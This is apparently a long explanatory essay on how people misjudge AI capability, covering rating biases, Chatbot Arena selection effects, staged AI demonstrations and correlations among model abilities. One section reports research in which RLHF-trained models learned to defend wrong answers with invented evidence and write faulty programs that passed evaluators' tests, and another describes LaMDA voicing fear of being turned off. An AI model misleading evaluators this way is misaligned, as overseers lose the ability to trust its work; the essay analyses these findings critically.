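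A more recent experiment suggests that such effects have limits. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested a computer mouse with an AI label. People expected more from it, but they neither performed better with it nor rated it more highly after using it. One possible reason is that people already know how a mouse should feel. If so, first impressions of a new kind of AI system may be more vulnerable to these effects, since few people have anything to compare it with.

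In these experiments, an AI label easily raised people's expectations, but it only sometimes raised their ratings and had little effect on measured results. A user's report that an AI helped a lot is therefore much weaker evidence than a record of what the user got done with and without it.

A chatbot's manner can also affect how competent people judge it to be. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot, each with a different personality. People's ratings of its competence differed moderately between versions, but their overall trust in it did not differ significantly. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found, however, that a chatbot that was very friendly but not competent seemed less human and frustrated its users.

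### Confident wording

A confident tone can mislead people judging whether an answer is correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of paid raters to score AI answers for overall quality and another group to mark specific faults, such as factual errors, repetition and irrelevance. The quality scores fell most when a model refused to answer, and much less when it made factual errors, which are harder to spot.

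As a check, the researchers sometimes swapped in a model's answer to a different question. The swapped answer was irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the question. Raters still marked more factual errors in it. They had apparently decided that the answer was bad and then found faults to match. A judge who likes a reply can similarly overlook its errors.

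Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer errors than the models' ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters thought they contained more. Raters' scores for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confident wording raises the scores, but the missed errors are hard to explain any other way.

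Mistakes in human judgment also matter for training models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters reward answers that only look right, the first model may learn to write more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing the same models before and after RLHF on questions about long stories and on programming problems. In the story task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it.

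Evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the work was barely more correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one type of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18 points. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to run. In one version of the story task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

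Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the training code. It cut the stories so short that for 86% to 88% of the questions, the model being trained didn't have the information it needed to answer. The model that gave out the rewards never saw the stories. The model being trained could therefore learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When they fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained rewards at the expense of accuracy.

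The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and their criticism concerns how the model came to write misleading arguments, not how people reacted to them. Although the evaluators could consult the story, they accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a persuasive argument can keep a hurried reader from noticing a wrong answer, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models as misleading as these were.

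### Length, bold type and votes

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous replies. The usual statistical method gives each model a score, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added separate scores for style, covering a reply's length, headings, lists and bold type. A model that won mainly because it wrote long replies would then score lower, because the method would attribute some of its wins to length.

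Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. But the adjustment treats useful detail the same as padding. Someone who asks for help with a proof may prefer the longer reply because it includes the missing steps.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) repeated the analysis with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar ranking run by the French government, and also measured vocabulary and sentence structure. Bold type and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently linked to winning, but each effect was small. Between two otherwise evenly matched replies, a typical difference (one standard deviation) in bold type would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, and one in vocabulary would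 raise it to about 54%.

Small effects can still matter in a ranking where many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with separate tests of ability and found no sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. If a model ranks highly in both, people probably like it for more than its layout, but their votes still don't directly measure whether its replies are correct.

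### Job interviews

Employers have long judged people's abilities from conversation, and even with people the method works less well than interviewers think. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for a particular term. The researchers also gave interviewers the student's earlier grades and told them that these were the best statistical predictor available.

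In one group, the student being interviewed gave random answers after the first ten minutes. Interviewers in this group could ask only questions with two possible answers. The student answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you enjoy studying history?" would get a no, because S and H come from different halves.

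The interviews ran smoothly, and the interviewers did not notice when answers were random. Those who got random answers were just as likely as those who got real ones to say that they had learned a lot about the person and had gained useful information. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, because an interviewer can fit almost any answer into a coherent story. They describe a real job candidate who had the wrong time and arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was early. The panel was impressed that she stayed composed despite being late.

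The interviews also made predictions worse. Interviewers' predictions correlated at 0.31 with the students' actual grades. When the same people predicted the grades of students they had not met, the correlation was 0.61, and using earlier grades alone would have given 0.65. Irrelevant impressions probably distracted the interviewers from the earlier grades, the one piece of information that helped.

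This second finding is less certain than the first, because the experiment used only seven sets of grades. In a follow-up with eight other students, 64 people watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and their predictions were about equally poor with and without an interview. Even after the researchers explained that half the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 people who had watched one of those thought the answers were genuine. In a third study, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview when predicting someone's grades.

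An informal chat with an AI system is much like these interviews. The user chooses the questions, rarely plans them in advance and can interpret a vague reply generously, as ELIZA's users did. Someone who already has good measurements of a system's performance might judge it less accurately after a pleasant conversation. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same performance record, letting half of them chat with the system, and asking both groups to predict how it will do on new tasks. The comparison with interviews applies less to a user who sets a difficult problem and checks the solution, since that is closer to a work trial.

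### What helps judges

Experience with AI helps some judges, but not consistently. In Li and colleagues' test of speech systems, the listeners most familiar with AI identified speakers correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger listeners also did better, so age may explain part of the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users had an advantage only when they were looking for GPT-5's answers. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Expertise in the topic of conversation doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since psychiatrists could not tell PARRY's transcripts from their patients'. Knowing how current systems write seems to be the most useful kind of experience, but it goes out of date as the systems change.

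There is less evidence about training judges. Hosking and colleagues suggest giving raters precise instructions and many examples, and Jones and Bergen suggest teaching judges the unusual questions that worked best, but neither team tested its proposal. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators practice and paid them more for correct decisions, but the evaluators still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave about stories after RLHF. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the practice helped. The evaluators also had only three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), while the people who established the correct answers had no time limit.

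Reviews cited by Dana and colleagues found that job interviews with set questions predict performance somewhat better than free conversation. A similar way to structure ratings of AI answers is to score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tried this after finding that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Separate scores considerably improved ratings by AI judges, especially on accuracy. They did not significantly improve ratings by ordinary people, and a separate accuracy score helps little when raters don't check the facts.

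AI judges are now much better than people at some of this work, but they also have weaknesses. On Jones and Bergen's transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, though both were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training. The persona prompt misled them too. Opus was right in 96% of games against machines without the prompt, including ELIZA, but only 59% of games against machines with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and people fell from 69% to 40%. The persona didn't affect GPTZero, but it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time because ELIZA's fixed phrases don't resemble a language model's writing. Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time, so Hager and colleagues suggest testing a combination of the two approaches.

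Li and colleagues found that nine general-purpose AI models were unreliable judges of spoken conversations. They then built a specialized model that rates a conversation on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and combines the ratings into a verdict. It worked well, and users can see which qualities led to each decision. A general model's explanation of its decision is less trustworthy. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's explanations listed detailed, readable answers as signs of AI, but its choices showed that it associated them with people.

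Spotting a machine is also a different skill from judging whether its answer is good. Feuer (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with direct measures of safety, knowledge or the ability to follow instructions. AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking, favoured long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this by estimating which answer the AI judge would have preferred if both had been the same length, which raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favour long answers, so closer agreement with them does not prove that the corrected ranking is better at recognising correct answers.

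## Public demonstrations and selected examples

A judge in a Turing test sees everything the machine types, but most people first see a new AI system in a recording, a stage show or a published text, where someone else has usually decided what to show them. This evidence resembles a medical case report, which can show that one patient recovered after taking a drug, but not how many others took it and stayed ill. To learn much from a demonstration, an observer needs details such as the conditions, the number of attempts and any help the system received.

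### SHRDLU's prepared dialogue

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table. In the dialogue that made it famous, the user tells it to pick up a big red block, and it first moves away the green one on top. When the user tells it to grasp "the pyramid" and there are several, it replies that it doesn't understand which one the user means. The user then defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program builds one. It also kept a record of its goals, so it could answer questions about why it had moved something.

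Winograd never hid the restriction to blocks, but readers of the dialogue couldn't see how much preparation had gone into it. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he said he had worked through the dialogue "line by line". The program would probably answer a new question if it was close to one of the prepared ones, he explained, but he hadn't tried to make it usable by a stranger. In his view, the pressure at the time to produce demonstrations led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", which looked good in the demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally.

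SHRDLU was an advance on ELIZA because it connected the user's words to objects, actions and its own earlier moves. Treating talk about blocks as a small portion of ordinary talk was an instance of the first-step fallacy. Each new subject would have needed its own hand-written knowledge, and machines eventually learned to converse about other subjects by training on huge amounts of text instead. Someone who saw the dialogue in 1970 and concluded that computers would one day follow such instructions was right, but could not tell from it how long that would take or whether Winograd's methods would make it possible.

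### Duplex and its human callers

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two phone calls at the company's developer conference. In one, a program called Duplex booked a haircut. In the other, it tried to reserve a table and responded appropriately when the restaurant turned out not to take bookings for small parties. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered the phone gave no sign of realising they were talking to a machine.

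The engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias wrote on Google's research blog that Duplex worked only in "closed domains", subjects narrow enough to explore thoroughly, and "cannot carry out general conversations". They added that it could recognise when it was unable to finish a call and signal to a human operator. Google disclosed the main restriction at once, though probably to a much smaller audience than heard the recordings. It was less open about how it had selected the calls. The news site Axios noticed that neither business gave its name on answering, as businesses usually do. It asked Google which businesses they were and whether anyone had edited the calls, but Google answered neither question.

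A year later Duplex was available in much of the United States, and reporters could try it. Google told The New York Times that people in a call centre started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls the software started, so humans took part in roughly 36 calls out of 100. In the newspaper's own small trial, people made three of the four successful bookings.

The program was real, but not quite what the audience had imagined. It could handle most calls of one kind, but listeners could not have worked out what share of those calls it handled from two successful recordings.

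### An essay made from eight drafts

In September 2020 The Guardian published an opinion piece under a headline saying that a robot had written the entire article. The piece, a fluent argument that people had nothing to fear from AI, was generated by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. According to a note below the text, the editors supplied instructions and opening lines, which Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, entered into the model. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors combined the best parts of each, cutting lines and paragraphs and rearranging some of the text. They added that they could have run any one of the essays whole, and that the editing took less time than it does for many human contributors' pieces.

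The note was candid, but it contradicted the headline. Readers also could not check the quality of the eight drafts, which were the best evidence of what GPT-3 could do.

Some arithmetic shows how much difference selection can make. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

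| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system succeeds 90% of the time or only 10%. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and it works, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the better system. If the company instead makes 20 attempts in private and shows one that worked, the viewer sees the same clip, but the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1, because either system would almost certainly have produced at least one success.

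Splicing drafts together is more powerful than choosing the best one. Suppose an essay has ten paragraphs, each with an even chance of being good, independently of the rest. About one draft in a thousand will be good throughout, so the chance that at least one of eight drafts will be is below 1%. But an editor who can take the best version of each paragraph from any of the eight has a 96% chance of assembling ten good ones. Real paragraphs have to fit together, and GPT-3's drafts may have been much better than these, so the calculation shows only that a good spliced essay can come from eight poor drafts.

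### The LaMDA interview

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine published an interview with the company's language model LaMDA as evidence that it was sentient. LaMDA's answers described feelings and a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine disclosed that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one text and edited some of their own questions, but none of the model's answers. According to press reports, a version that circulated inside Google said the interview combined nine conversations from two days, with some exchanges reordered and some tangents left out.

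The questions probably mattered more than the editing. Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and LaMDA agreed. But when Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine told her she got this answer because she had treated LaMDA like a robot. The writer Janelle Shane then ran an informal control by interviewing GPT-3 about being a squirrel, and it gave an enthusiastic account of running, jumping and eating.

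If a model will agree with whatever its questioner suggests, its agreement is almost no evidence for or against the suggestion, even in an unedited transcript. Google said that it had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it, and dismissed Lemoine in July 2022. His interview with LaMDA was much better evidence of conversational skill than of sentience. Few people outside Google had seen a program keep up such a long and coherent exchange. The public could try something similar in 2023, when Google released the chatbot Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA.

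### Staged video and remote control

Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, plays with objects and makes hand gestures while a voice comments on them almost instantly. Gemini seems to be watching and listening. In the description under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's outputs. It did not mention that it had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage, which it confirmed to Bloomberg.

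A post on Google's developer blog listed some of the real prompts. In the video, a hand makes three shapes in turn and the voice announces, without any help, that the game is rock, paper, scissors. In reality, someone had shown Gemini all three pictures together, asked what the person was doing, and added the hint that it was a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what such an experience "could look like".

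Gemini could recognise a game from three photographs and a hint, which was a respectable result in 2023. But Google had staged the parts that impressed people most, in which Gemini appeared to follow live action, decide when to speak and work out what mattered without being prompted.

In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks, played games and chatted in person with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Much of what was disclosed about how the robots worked came from guests' videos of these conversations. One robot's voice declined to say how much of its behaviour was AI, and another's said that a human was assisting it. The Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas, who attended, told clients he understood that the robots relied on remote human operators, and Bloomberg reported that some of their abilities depended on such operators.

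Tesla had been clearer about an earlier demonstration. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed a hand at the edge of the picture that seemed to be guiding the robot. Musk added that Optimus couldn't yet fold a shirt autonomously, but certainly would in future.

Remote control weakens a demonstration as evidence of a machine's ability more than selection does. The machine still produces a selected success itself, but a robot's jokes at the party may have shown only its operator's sense of humor. The party did provide some evidence about the hardware, because a robot needs capable hands and good balance to pour drinks even when a person controls it. It provided very little evidence about the software that would have to replace the operator.

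### One minute on video

On 1 October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced a system that converses in real time with a generated moving face and voice. Tavus' *Griffin* presents it as the first model to pass a "real-time, video Turing test", because 48% of participants thought they had talked with a real person. Most video agents use a chain of programs to transcribe each remark, write a reply, and turn the reply into speech and pictures. Griffin does all of this in one system, so it can nod while the other person is speaking or stop when they interrupt.

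*ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, for which Tavus recruited people in the United States and Europe through an independent research platform. Tavus told them that they would spend a minute talking to another participant about their plans for the year, but each instead spoke to Griffin-Lite, a preview version. They then rated the conversation and, only at the end of the survey, answered whether they thought their partner might have been an AI. Of 54 people, 26 had taken it for a human.

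With so few participants, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. Tavus's previous system fooled one person out of 41 in a similar test, which gives a range from below 1% to about 13%. That range is far lower, so luck can't plausibly explain the improvement.

The standard for passing is less clear. Tavus's participants met only one partner, so the 50% mark of three-party tests doesn't apply. The 48% should be compared with how often people in the same situation would accept a real caller as real. If that figure were 95%, for example, participants would correctly identify about 73% of callers in an even mix of people and machines, and the machine would be fairly easy to detect.

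The cover story helped the system pass as human. Like the vice president at BBN who typed to ELIZA, these people had no reason to look for a computer, and more than half of them never suspected one during the call. Those who did usually became suspicious within the first 20 seconds. Warning participants might therefore lower the success rate more than lengthening the call would. Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging 79% among those who took the system for human and 81% among those who recognised it. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how the system would do in a ten-minute call, on a difficult subject, in other languages or against someone trying to expose it.

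Tavus also designed and ran the test itself, and a company can choose the face, the topic and when to publish. It deserves some credit for reporting how badly its own earlier product did. That product is a second example from 2026. On 10 September, Tavus had introduced Phoenix-4.5, which draws the faces in the earlier system, as the closest AI had come to passing the Turing test face to face. Three weeks later, the company's own figures showed that the system built on Phoenix-4.5 passed about 2% of the time. The September claim may have been true, but customers could not tell from it how far the system was from passing.

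Some of the evidence for Griffin-Lite comes from a benchmark that Tavus didn't write. Nvidia's VideoFDB uses 237 excerpts from real video calls to test how well a system picks up signals such as pauses and glances, and how naturally it responds. Antipov reports that Griffin-Lite scored 3.73 out of 5 for perception and 3.83 for its own reactions, while people scored 4.20 and 3.92. These scores support the claim that it is unusually good at the manner of conversation. Neither the scores nor a minute of talk about the coming year can show whether it could give sound advice on a contract.

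The result is already useful to people worried about fraud, because victims of an impostor also don't expect a machine, and one minute may be enough to fool them. Tavus has so far given the system only to selected testers. Before releasing it more widely, the company plans to add ways to tell people they are talking to an AI.

### Choosing the best score

A place on a leaderboard can also be a selected example. Developers may test unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before deciding which to release, and the Arena publishes scores only for models that become public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about two million Arena comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting versions on a separate ranking for images.

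Every score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some come out too high by luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

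LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins overlap and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise. By the selection formula, the benefit grows with the number of versions. With margins this wide, one version in 40 will score more than about 21 points too high by luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, the chance that at least one scores that much too high is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%.

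The two sides disagree more about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't settle it, because they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. More versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. LMArena adds that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means that voters prefer a model about 52% of the time, while a 100-point lead means 64%. An 11-point gain would change a model's rank where scores are close, but it would hardly affect how people judge the model's ability.

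As LMArena says, luck also affects a model's score less after release, because new users keep voting. If the model collects as many fresh votes as it had in testing, the excess due to luck roughly halves. The company nevertheless promised to label a score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. By promising this sensible precaution, the company concedes that early scores can mislead.

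If voters really do prefer one version of a model, it will keep its lead as more votes come in. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the Arena helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on why voters like that version and whether the public gets it. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which surprised users who had found it unremarkable. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this was probably because Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". According to TechCrunch, the version Meta released came 32nd when the Arena tested it. More votes for the first version would have made its score more precise, but no more relevant to people using the released version.

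In its first response, the Arena said that its rule of publishing only the released model's score stops developers from reporting the highest score they got in testing. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. Readers also don't see the other scores, which they could use to judge how good a company's models usually are. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of abandoned versions.

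"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the effect of training a model on questions from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the training from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Although the size of that gain is uncertain, one would expect preparation for a test to produce this pattern of large improvement on one kind of test and little improvement elsewhere.

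Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena and says it received too few comparisons. LMArena depends on the ranking's reputation. It says any developer may test as many versions as its systems can handle, though Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so in the period they studied.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes more broadly from this work that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than performance in long, consequential tasks. It is right about long tasks, because most votes follow a short exchange, but it overstates the role of persuasion. Users notice many wrong answers and broken programs, and several hundred points separate the Arena's strongest models from its weakest, far more than lucky selection could produce. The doubts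 apply mainly to small gaps between neighbouring models and to versions that a developer has tuned to appeal to voters.

### What one success can prove

One genuine success at a task refutes the claim that no machine can do it, however many times machines fail, provided the task is too complicated to get right by accident. If GPT-3 had written 999 bad essays and one good one, the claim that language models can't write a good essay would still have been false. Mathematicians call this an existence proof, which shows that something exists but not how common it is.

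A demonstration proves only that the machine could do what it did itself, under the conditions of the demonstration. Duplex's calls proved that software could book a haircut by phone. The Gemini video proved that a model could interpret photographs with some prompting, but not that it could follow a live scene. A demonstration of a remotely operated robot proves nothing about autonomy, although other robots may be autonomous.

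Sceptics sometimes also err by treating evidence that a demonstration was staged as evidence that the ability is far away. Google was selling phones with Duplex within months of the disputed recordings. In spring 2025, less than a year and a half after the staged Gemini video of December 2023, it began to let users of the Gemini app point a phone's camera at things and talk about them live, which is close to what the video had appeared to show. Outside AI, Apple's engineers have described how Steve Jobs had to follow a fixed sequence of steps when he presented the first iPhone in January 2007, because the prototype tended to crash otherwise. Customers could buy the phone that June.

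These examples are not a representative sample, because people remember the demonstrations that led to products and forget most of the others. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often, or how soon, what a staged demonstration shows becomes real. That would require listing demonstrations from a given period before knowing how they turned out, and then following all of them.

Demonstrators can easily strengthen their evidence by letting the audience choose the task, announcing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting the failures. Google provided somewhat stronger evidence in May 2024 with a video of Project Astra, a prototype assistant that answered spoken questions about whatever a phone's camera was pointing at. The company said it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time, which ruled out the editing that had spoiled the Gemini video, but it didn't say how many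 takes it had filmed.

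## How far one ability predicts another

A demonstration shows what a machine did once, and viewers have to guess what else it can do. How well they guess depends on how they generalize from one success to other tasks, and on how closely the AI system's abilities are related. Economists and computer scientists have studied these guesses in experiments on users. Researchers have studied the abilities with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

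### What people expect after one answer

A person who sees a model get a physics question right may expect it to manage elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them a model's right or wrong answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

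When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimates, so the survey concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. The researchers used the survey responses to train BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. On random pairs, BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

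Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight language models. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best. For a user who requires 99% confidence because mistakes would be serious, GPT-4 came last, behind much weaker models. They conclude that a short exchange with a strong model can make people overconfident about it.

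This reversal is smaller than it sounds. GPT-4 was still ahead for a user who required 90% confidence. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust answers that turn out to be wrong, and the published figures imply an average confidence in such answers of about 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, the small model that ranked first. The two-point difference matters less than how high both figures are. In one example from the survey, people saw Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly and became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it then got wrong.

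Many such guesses are based on the assumption that problems that are hard for people will also be hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. They gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT and to adults, whose error rates showed how hard each problem was for people. ChatGPT got more than 82% right, but people's error rates were almost useless for predicting which ones.

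In the main experiment, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving a selection of the problems. On average they gave it about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest, but its real success rate was around 80% at every level of difficulty. Another 222 people estimated how a randomly chosen person would do, and they correctly expected less success on harder problems.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and let them revise their estimate of its chance of solving a different, difficult problem. Success on a hard problem raised estimates more than success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points according to the fitted trend. This would be a sensible way to judge a student, but ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. The same reasoning may help explain why good conversation impresses people so much. Most people would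 struggle to discuss Kant or improvise a sonnet, so they are likely to treat a machine that can do either as generally capable.

The experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

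Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed 240 people as they used one simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was three to four points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so bad first estimates were slow to improve. These estimates affected behavior because people decided whether to rely on the assistant mainly by how accurate they believed it was.

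Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as a mistake, because rational users would start afresh with each task. Starting afresh is rational only if accuracy on one task doesn't help predict accuracy on the next. That was the case in their simulation, but the participants couldn't know it, and with real AI systems accuracy on one task often does help predict accuracy on the next.

### Do AI abilities go together?

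People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do better than average on tests of memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning too. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation among people at 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, a person who beats 84% of others on one test will on average beat about 69% on another. So in people, talking well is real but modest evidence of other abilities.

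Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between test scores. In people, the largest, called the general factor, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Psychologists still dispute whether it is a single real capacity or only a summary of many overlapping ones. Predictions based on it work for people either way, but nobody could assume they would also work for language models.

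Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, averaging 0.56. Three factors fitted the scores best: reasoning, comprehension, and "language modelling", or predicting the next word of ordinary text. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with next-word prediction, and the margin of error for the latter included zero. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text.

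With so few models, the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, and all the models dated from 2020 to early 2023. Even so, the weak link between next-word prediction and reasoning is a reason not to assume that a model that writes natural-sounding text also reasons well.

Ilić and Gignac compared a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense. Every correlation was positive, the average was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. By this measure, models' abilities correlated more strongly than people's do. This is partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable. The tests were also less varied than a full human intelligence test and included no spatial problems.

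*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a similar analysis of the test results behind the group's Epoch Capabilities Index. One component accounted for about half of the variation. Epoch AI separately reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, or standard tests, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

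These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds alone, shoe size would barely predict vocabulary. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on different tests will correlate when the models span many years. Epoch AI notes this problem itself.

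In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven from the following six months. It accounted for 64% among four later models, released after developers had begun to train some models specifically for step-by-step reasoning. Abilities may have become less closely related as developers specialised. But random scores for four models on four tests would typically give about 60%, so the last group is too small to show whether a general factor was still present.

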